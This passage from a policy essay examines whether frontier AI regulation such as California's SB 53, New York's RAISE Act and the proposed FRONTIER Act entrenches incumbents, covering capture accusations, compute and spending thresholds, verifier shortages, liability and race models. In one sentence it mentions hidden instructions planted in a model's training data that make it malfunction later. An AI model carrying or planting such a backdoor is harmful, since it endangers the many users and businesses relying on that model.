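### SB 53, RAISE and campaign money

SB 53, the law that followed, dropped the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. An official analysis for the California Legislature lists eight registered opponents in September 2025, including the state Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups, such as TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The supporters are mostly nonprofits and unions, with a few small companies such as the AI startup Elicit. No leading AI developer is on either list.

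Anthropic had announced its support for the bill the day before the analysis verified those lists. Anthropic (2025) said that the law would formalise what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and would create a "level playing field" by stopping competitors from cutting back on safety disclosures. Anthropic may have sincerely wanted to prevent a race to the bottom, or it may have wanted to make rivals pay for measures it had already paid for. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, no other major AI company publicly supported the bill, and OpenAI said that it could "live with it" only after the bill had passed.

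New York's RAISE Act divided the companies less. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained in June 2025 that large fines in an early version could endanger smaller companies. When the governor signed the act that December, Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support but still asked for a federal law. They disagreed again in 2026 over independent testing in the Massachusetts bill.

Donors on both sides of the debate over AI regulation have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates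 who want stronger safeguards.

These donations look more like a disagreement within the industry than a joint plan by incumbents. Brockman helps run one of the two leading developers, yet he has paid for a campaign against the kind of state law that supposedly protects the company.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging startups.

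Clark called the attack perplexing. According to The Decoder, he said that Anthropic would have preferred a national standard but backed SB 53 because Congress was moving slowly. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could help the whole industry, and compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. Amodei replied in a public statement that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic would gain nothing from harming startups because they were among its most important customers.

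The point about exemptions is strong because SB 53 requires so little of developers below that revenue threshold. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want many startups that pay to build applications on Claude and still want none that take its business by training competing base models.

Sacks made a different argument in September 2026, after Amodei and Altman had both called for AI companies to pace their progress. In a post reproduced by Townhall (2026), he said that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without an antitrust waiver, an approval process that replaced product liability, or evaluators to police competitors who were further behind. If they refused to slow down until they got their preferred rules, he would take it as "another bid for regulatory capture".

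In the September essay quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei answered that regulation would also cover companies unwilling to cooperate. If Anthropic stopped alone, a less careful competitor might take the lead. A company worried about this and a company that wanted to burden its rivals would both ask for a rule that binds everyone, so the request doesn't reveal the motive. Unilateral sacrifices are better evidence. Anthropic has since delayed training one of its own models, but even that is ambiguous because a delay also saves money.

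The American Conservative suggests that large AI companies' real reason for supporting regulation is to save money. They spend enormous sums because they fear being overtaken, and an agreed slowdown would let them all spend less. This motive is plausible, but it concerns competition among the existing leaders, who could profit from a slowdown even if it kept no newcomers out.

Sacks also claimed that the evaluation group METR has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The American Conservative reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR takes no money from AI companies. These connections would matter most if a law gave METR power over Anthropic's competitors, and they are a reason to approve more than one evaluator.

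### Capture can also mean weaker rules

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), an early study, suggests that keeping rivals out is only a small part of the problem. In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including four in Europe. The experts were congressional staff, researchers and people from advocacy groups and think tanks, and none worked for a company developing general-purpose models.

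Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition. One thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run might cost a billion dollars. Another said developers were not yet trying to build such barriers because they were not yet commercially successful. The leading developers now earn billions of dollars, so that reason is out of date.

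The researchers also asked how companies influence policy. The table shows the most common answers.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 | Arguing that regulation would lose a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Paying for university research |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of how a model was trained |
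| Status | 7 | Officials deferring to famous technology executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing policymakers through news coverage |

Any company with money, including a newcomer, can use these channels to seek stricter or weaker rules. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French official who had co-founded the startup Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral from requirements in the EU's AI Act.

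Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The study was small, and it took place before any government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. It recorded the beliefs of informed outsiders, so it cannot show what companies intended. But industry already had a large advantage in lobbying. By one count the paper cites, industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

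Later work also emphasises efforts to avoid regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 249 instances of what it classes as capture. One of the most common justifications it found was that regulation stifles innovation, and critics of Anthropic make a similar argument. Supporters and opponents of regulation can therefore accuse each other of capture, and Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some companies that make the accusation.

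Other industries may also try to use an AI regulator to limit competition. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers in recent decades, and that lawyers, doctors and teachers threatened by AI may have more reason to do so. Similarly, Stigler found that states in the 1930s tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where trucks competed most directly with railways. Rules that protect other industries from AI could harm both AI incumbents and newcomers.

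### Motive and effect are separate questions

Even if Anthropic supported SB 53 only to make its competitors publish safety plans, the law would still require very little of a startup without revenue, so it would do newcomers almost no harm.

Regulation can favor large companies even when its sponsors don't intend it to. Bernie Sanders's proposed pause could hurt startups more than the leading AI companies, though nobody accuses him of trying to enrich those companies. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) discusses the economist Sam Peltzman's point that the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to leave the industry.

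Motives matter more when a law leaves important details to be decided later. If a statute requires an "independent audit" without defining it, companies will lobby over the definition, and an incumbent could push for a standard that only it can afford to meet. Officials should then know who drafted the standard and what it would cost a developer with no revenue.

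## How could a law avoid entrenching incumbents, and would that make it less safe?

A law can protect newcomers without giving up much safety if it decides whose models need testing separately from who pays for the tests. Exempting small companies from every requirement is good for competition, but a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if its developer has no revenue. Public funding for tests, and duties that grow with a company's spending, would lower the cost of entry with less risk than a full exemption. Some theoretical work suggests that having fewer developers would itself be safer, but that depends on which kind of disaster one fears. A safety rule that binds every developer could bring some of the same benefit without closing the market.

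### Revenue and spending tests

These tests spare a startup the fixed cost of compliance when it can least afford it, but they can also miss a rich company that sells nothing. The FRONTIER Act's strictest tier covers only developers that meet both a revenue test and a spending test. Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it had any revenue, and so avoid outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues give Safe Superintelligence as an example of a developer that does not prioritize releasing products.

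King wants the law to cover any company that meets either test. This would do little to keep new companies out, because one that has spent $10 billion in three years could pay for a $10 million audit with 0.3% of its annual spending. Spending is probably the better test, because it gives some idea of how powerful a model a company could train as well as whether it can afford to comply, while revenue shows only the latter.

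### Regulating companies instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws stop using a model's training computation to decide whom they cover. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that computation is becoming hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to count that computation. Training computation is also a worse guide to capability than it used to be. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

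For a startup, the main benefit is certainty about whether the law applies, since it knows how much it has spent. Reporting could also be cheaper. A law aimed at models has to define when a modified model counts as new, whereas a law aimed at companies could require regular reports on whatever the company was building. A law aimed at companies could also cover dangers that do not come from any single model, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of a valuable training method.

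This rule would leave a larger gap in coverage. The hypothetical laboratory from earlier sections spent $1.5 billion in two years and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If it spent $750 million in each year, the rule would not cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the objection that a rule for the biggest spenders will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, so they put more hope in making infrastructure harder to attack.

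### Thresholds that change

Raising a compute threshold as computing gets cheaper keeps smaller companies exempt, but better algorithms can make models below the threshold dangerous. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that rules based on scale worked well while bigger training runs were the main source of progress, because regulators could see who was buying the chips and roughly predict what the models could do. Developers now get more of their gains in other ways.

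King thinks officials should be able to lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold as well as raise it, and that the law should also cover any model that scores high enough on official tests of dangerous abilities. These changes would make the law safer but less predictable, and investors demand higher returns when rules are unpredictable. Requiring officials to give long notice before lowering the threshold would help, though perhaps the law should cover models that score too high on the tests without that delay.

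Companies also change their behavior to stay below thresholds. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation in 2023, compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. A developer could similarly count its computation in a way that keeps it under the threshold. The incentive to do this is strongest if all the duties begin at one threshold, so a law that adds duties at several thresholds should weaken it.

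### Time for new companies to comply

A grace period longer than the FRONTIER Act's 90 days would let a startup spread its hiring over a year or more, but its models could go unchecked in the meantime.

The danger would be smaller if the law postponed only some duties. Toner and Fist thought protection against theft was the safety requirement closest to being ready for legislation, because existing software standards already covered much of it. The law could require a new developer to protect its weights and report incidents from its first day, but give it 18 months to write a full safety framework and hire an auditor. A stolen model is dangerous immediately, while an incomplete framework at a company with one model probably does less harm.

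### Public money for testing and computing

If the government paid for tests, a small company could undergo the same checks as a large one without facing the same bill. Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of money, including insurers, a fund run by the regulator, and a levy on the industry. Suppose that testing ten developers costs $100 million a year and that their combined annual revenue is $200 billion. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would cover the tests, and a developer with no revenue would pay nothing.

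King reports that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised about this much, $100 million a year, for CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Even with public funding, the startup's engineers must set up access and answer questions, and the startup may have to wait for a tester. The testing centre would also depend on Congress for its budget.

Public computing would lower the cost of training instead. The government could buy time on large clusters and give it to researchers and startups. With $100 million a year, it could give five startups $20 million worth of computing each, about a seventh of the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP run. That would pay for many experiments but not for training a frontier model. The program could do more for safety if some of the computing time went to academics who wanted to examine existing models. Helping more companies build powerful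 models adds to the danger, but the government could require recipients to meet security and testing standards.

### Approval by default

Automatic approval after a deadline would limit a startup's wait, but more of the dangerous models would get through if the regulator were understaffed. Suppose ten models in every thousand are dangerous and a full review catches eight of them. If the regulator ran out of time on a fifth of models, 3.6 dangerous ones per thousand would get through on average instead of two. Limiting automatic approval to models that stay on the developer's own servers would reduce the harm, because the developer could still switch them off.

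The FRONTIER Act needs no such deadline, because it does not require approval. A developer that receives a provisional emergency order has ten days to ask for a hearing. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce must then decide within 30 days and show that adequate evidence supports the order. Each 90-day renewal of a final order requires a new finding of imminent danger. These limits help a company with little cash, although courts could review a provisional order before the final order only on constitutional grounds.

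### Liability in place of approval

A company that faces only lawsuits can launch without waiting for approval. But a small company may not be able to pay for the harm it causes, which gives it less reason to prevent that harm.

For example, a precaution costing $20 million might reduce the chance of a $1 billion accident from 5% to 1%. That would reduce the expected damages by $40 million, so the precaution is worth taking. An incumbent that could pay the full damages would have a financial reason to take it. But a startup with $100 million in assets can't lose more than that, so the precaution would reduce its expected losses by only $4 million, less than it costs.

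The law could require insurance. An insurer that understood the risk would charge this startup at least $50 million without the precaution or $10 million with it. The startup would take the precaution and pay $30 million in all for the precaution and the premium, three times the cost of the hypothetical $10 million audit. So liability is cheap for startups mainly when somebody else bears part of the risk. Insurance may also be hard to buy, since Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun to exclude harm from AI. And no insurance policy could compensate people for a catastrophe that killed millions.

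Some proposals combine liability with voluntary checks. Ball's plan, which *Liability for Misuse of Models* summarises, would handle civil liability for customers' misuse of a model through government-licensed private standards bodies. California has adopted a milder scheme. Audits are optional but can help reduce a developer's liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad legal shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. Such a shield might also favour incumbents, which have more assets to protect and can more easily pay for the audit.

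### Will there be enough independent auditors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full time on frontier safety evaluation at specialist nonprofits and government institutes at the beginning of 2026. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

The FRONTIER Act would require only very large developers to hire a licensed verifier, so a shortage of qualified people would affect newcomers indirectly. If there were 300 qualified people and five very large developers each needed 50, everyone else would have to share the remaining 50, including a newly "large" developer with 90 days to find someone for its yearly compliance audit. The bill makes that search easier by requiring compliance auditors to show only that they are competent, not that they hold a licence. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each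 other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result.

Incumbents could also gain from conflicts of interest. A verifier that earned most of its income from one large client would lose far more by offending it than by offending a startup. Its staff might also hope to work for that client. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, when auditors who competed for their clients' business sometimes approved whatever they saw.

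The bill tries to deal with each of these problems, with some gaps.

| Problem | What the FRONTIER Act does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Too few verifiers | The duty to hire one begins at least a year after the government licenses the first with room for a client; verifiers may subcontract to specialists | One verifier with room for one client starts the clock for every very large developer |
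| Verifiers' fear of lawsuits | Immunity from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct | Victims have one less party to sue |
| Dependence on the industry | Verifiers must show that they are independent and report their funding, and can lose their licences | The developer still chooses its verifier |
| Weak competition among verifiers | The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reports yearly on their number, capacity, independence and barriers to entry | The office can only recommend changes; nothing caps fees or obliges a verifier to accept a client |

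A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be honest, but it could also make them reluctant to take on a fast-growing challenger whose systems they did not know.

Supporters expect competition to solve much of this. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted licensed verifiers, wants them to compete by improving their methods. King argues that no developer would choose a slow, incompetent or expensive verifier. That is probably true, but a developer might also prefer a lenient one, so the system depends on officials being willing to revoke verifiers' licences. Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors" that could set standards and penalise bad work, modelled on the body that supervises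 American accounting firms. They would also train academic researchers to join audits. A larger supply of auditors should help entrants by shortening waits and lowering fees.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, object to relying so heavily on the industry. They criticise a draft bill from Anthropic that would let companies pay their own evaluators, and point out that FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator that Hassabis wants to copy, works only because a government agency supervises it. They want a new agency that would both require safety tests and promote competition. Such an agency would at least have to consider what a test costs a newcomer, though it might sometimes have to give up some safety for competition, or some competition for safety.

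### Would fewer developers be safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that the entry of new developers is a benefit a safety law should try to preserve.

In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them.

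If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, every team chooses the same level of safety:

safety = μ ÷ (n × e), up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of teams. Cutting a little safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the cut makes a disaster more likely only if that team wins, which happens less often in a crowded race. Each team therefore has less reason to be careful. The table shows the chance of disaster when e is 0.5, so that a rival's safe victory is worth half as much as one's own.

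| Number of teams | Abilities vary a little (μ = 1) | Abilities vary more (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 5 | 60% | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 60% |

According to the abstract of *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams do the most harm when taking risks matters more than skill. The paper also finds, surprisingly, that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Disclosure rules could therefore increase risk-taking if the reports reveal how close a company's rivals are.

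The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has only one prize, teams that differ only in ability, and no regulator. If a law required every team to choose a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10%, however many teams competed. But if the law exempted one team, that team could cut its precautions and would be more likely to win. The model therefore supports a common minimum standard at least as strongly as it supports having fewer teams, and it gives a reason not to exempt any team that could win.

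A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), has similar results. It models labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Adding labs makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

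A common rule makes a much bigger difference in that model. Gan's main scenario has three labs and assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race. A rule that made all three move at the pace that is best for them jointly would reduce this to about 4%. One lab slowing down alone would reduce it much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. The numbers depend on the assumed 75%, but the scenario shows that limiting the market to three companies would not be enough to stop a race.

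Limiting the field to two companies might not prevent a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two companies that can each race or pause while safety research catches up. In one equilibrium, the company that is behind always races, while the leader races until it has a chosen lead and then pauses. A comfortable lead therefore lets the leader be careful, which is an argument against helping followers. But under some conditions, two companies that start level never stop racing.

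An American law that deterred startups would also leave the existing leaders racing one another, and would not remove any Chinese developers.

### The dangers of having only a few

The risk that one of many developers causes a disaster is different from the risk that a developer everyone depends on fails. Suppose each developer independently has a 5% chance of a serious failure. With five developers, the chance that at least one fails is about 23%. If any failure could start a pandemic, a single developer would be much safer than five.

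But suppose a failure harms only the developer's own customers, and the five have equal shares of the market. Most customers would be harmed at once only if at least three developers failed, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. With a single developer, the chance that most customers would be harmed at once would be 5%. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples of such failures, including hidden instructions in a model's training data that make it malfunction later. If hundreds of millions of people and businesses used the same model, many systems across the economy could fail together.

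Concentration could also weaken regulation. When the government briefly suspended access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, customers could use another company's. If there had been no other company, officials might have hesitated to act.

Evaluators have a similar problem. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings because they need developers' cooperation to get access to future models. If there are several developers, an evaluator that angers one can still work with the others. Rivals can also hire a company's disillusioned employees and test its public claims.

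A company with a far superior AI, or a government that controlled the company, could also use that AI to gain political or military power. Competitors with similar models would make that harder. Armstrong's model omits this danger because, in it, any victory without an accident is safe.

Which danger matters more depends on how much harm a single careless developer could do. The case for having few developers is strong if many companies could soon train models that make engineered pandemics easy, but weak if the most likely disasters come from dependence or abuse of power. A law can apply the same tests for catastrophic abilities to every developer that reaches a certain level, and make the rest of the paperwork depend on the developer's size, without choosing how many developers there should be.

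### An entrant with 40 staff

Suppose a startup with 40 employees has just trained its first model using slightly more than 10^26 FLOP. It has spent $700 million on AI in three years, now spends $20 million a month, and has no revenue. The table compares three laws. The uniform law gives every frontier developer the duties that the FRONTIER Act reserves for very large ones. The tiered law is the Act as drafted, and the third law adds a government-funded test for dangerous abilities, which the startup must take before release. The staffing and cost figures are illustrative.

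| | Uniform rule | Tiered rule | Tiered rule with a funded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model report and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety framework and yearly audit | Yes | No | No |
| Continuous outside assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Test for dangerous abilities | As part of the assessment | No | Yes, within 30 days |
| Possible emergency suspension | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Employees needed | 7 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
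| Yearly cost to the startup | $9.5 million | $250,000 | $375,000 |
| Yearly cost to the government for testing | None | None | $2 million |

The uniform rule would cost the startup about 4% of its yearly spending, which it could survive. Assigning seven of its 40 employees to compliance would hurt more, since an incumbent with 5,000 employees could assign 70, or 1.4% of its staff. The shortage of verifiers could hurt even more, because the startup could owe up to $60 million in fines if it could not hire one until 60 days after its deadline.

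The tiered rule removes almost all of this burden, and most of the scrutiny. The startup's model report would have to describe any assessments of catastrophic risk made under its safety framework, but a company in the lowest tier does not need a framework, so the startup could have no such assessments to describe. The startup could also stay in that tier for years, because it now spends $20 million a month and would have to average about $28 million a month to reach $1 billion in 36 months.

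With the funded test, the startup could lose up to a month, or $20 million of spending, if it had nothing useful to do while it waited. This is the only large cost that the test adds, and the startup could avoid much of it by giving the testers an early version of the model. If the testers found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the startup would have to fix the model or risk an emergency order, as any incumbent would.
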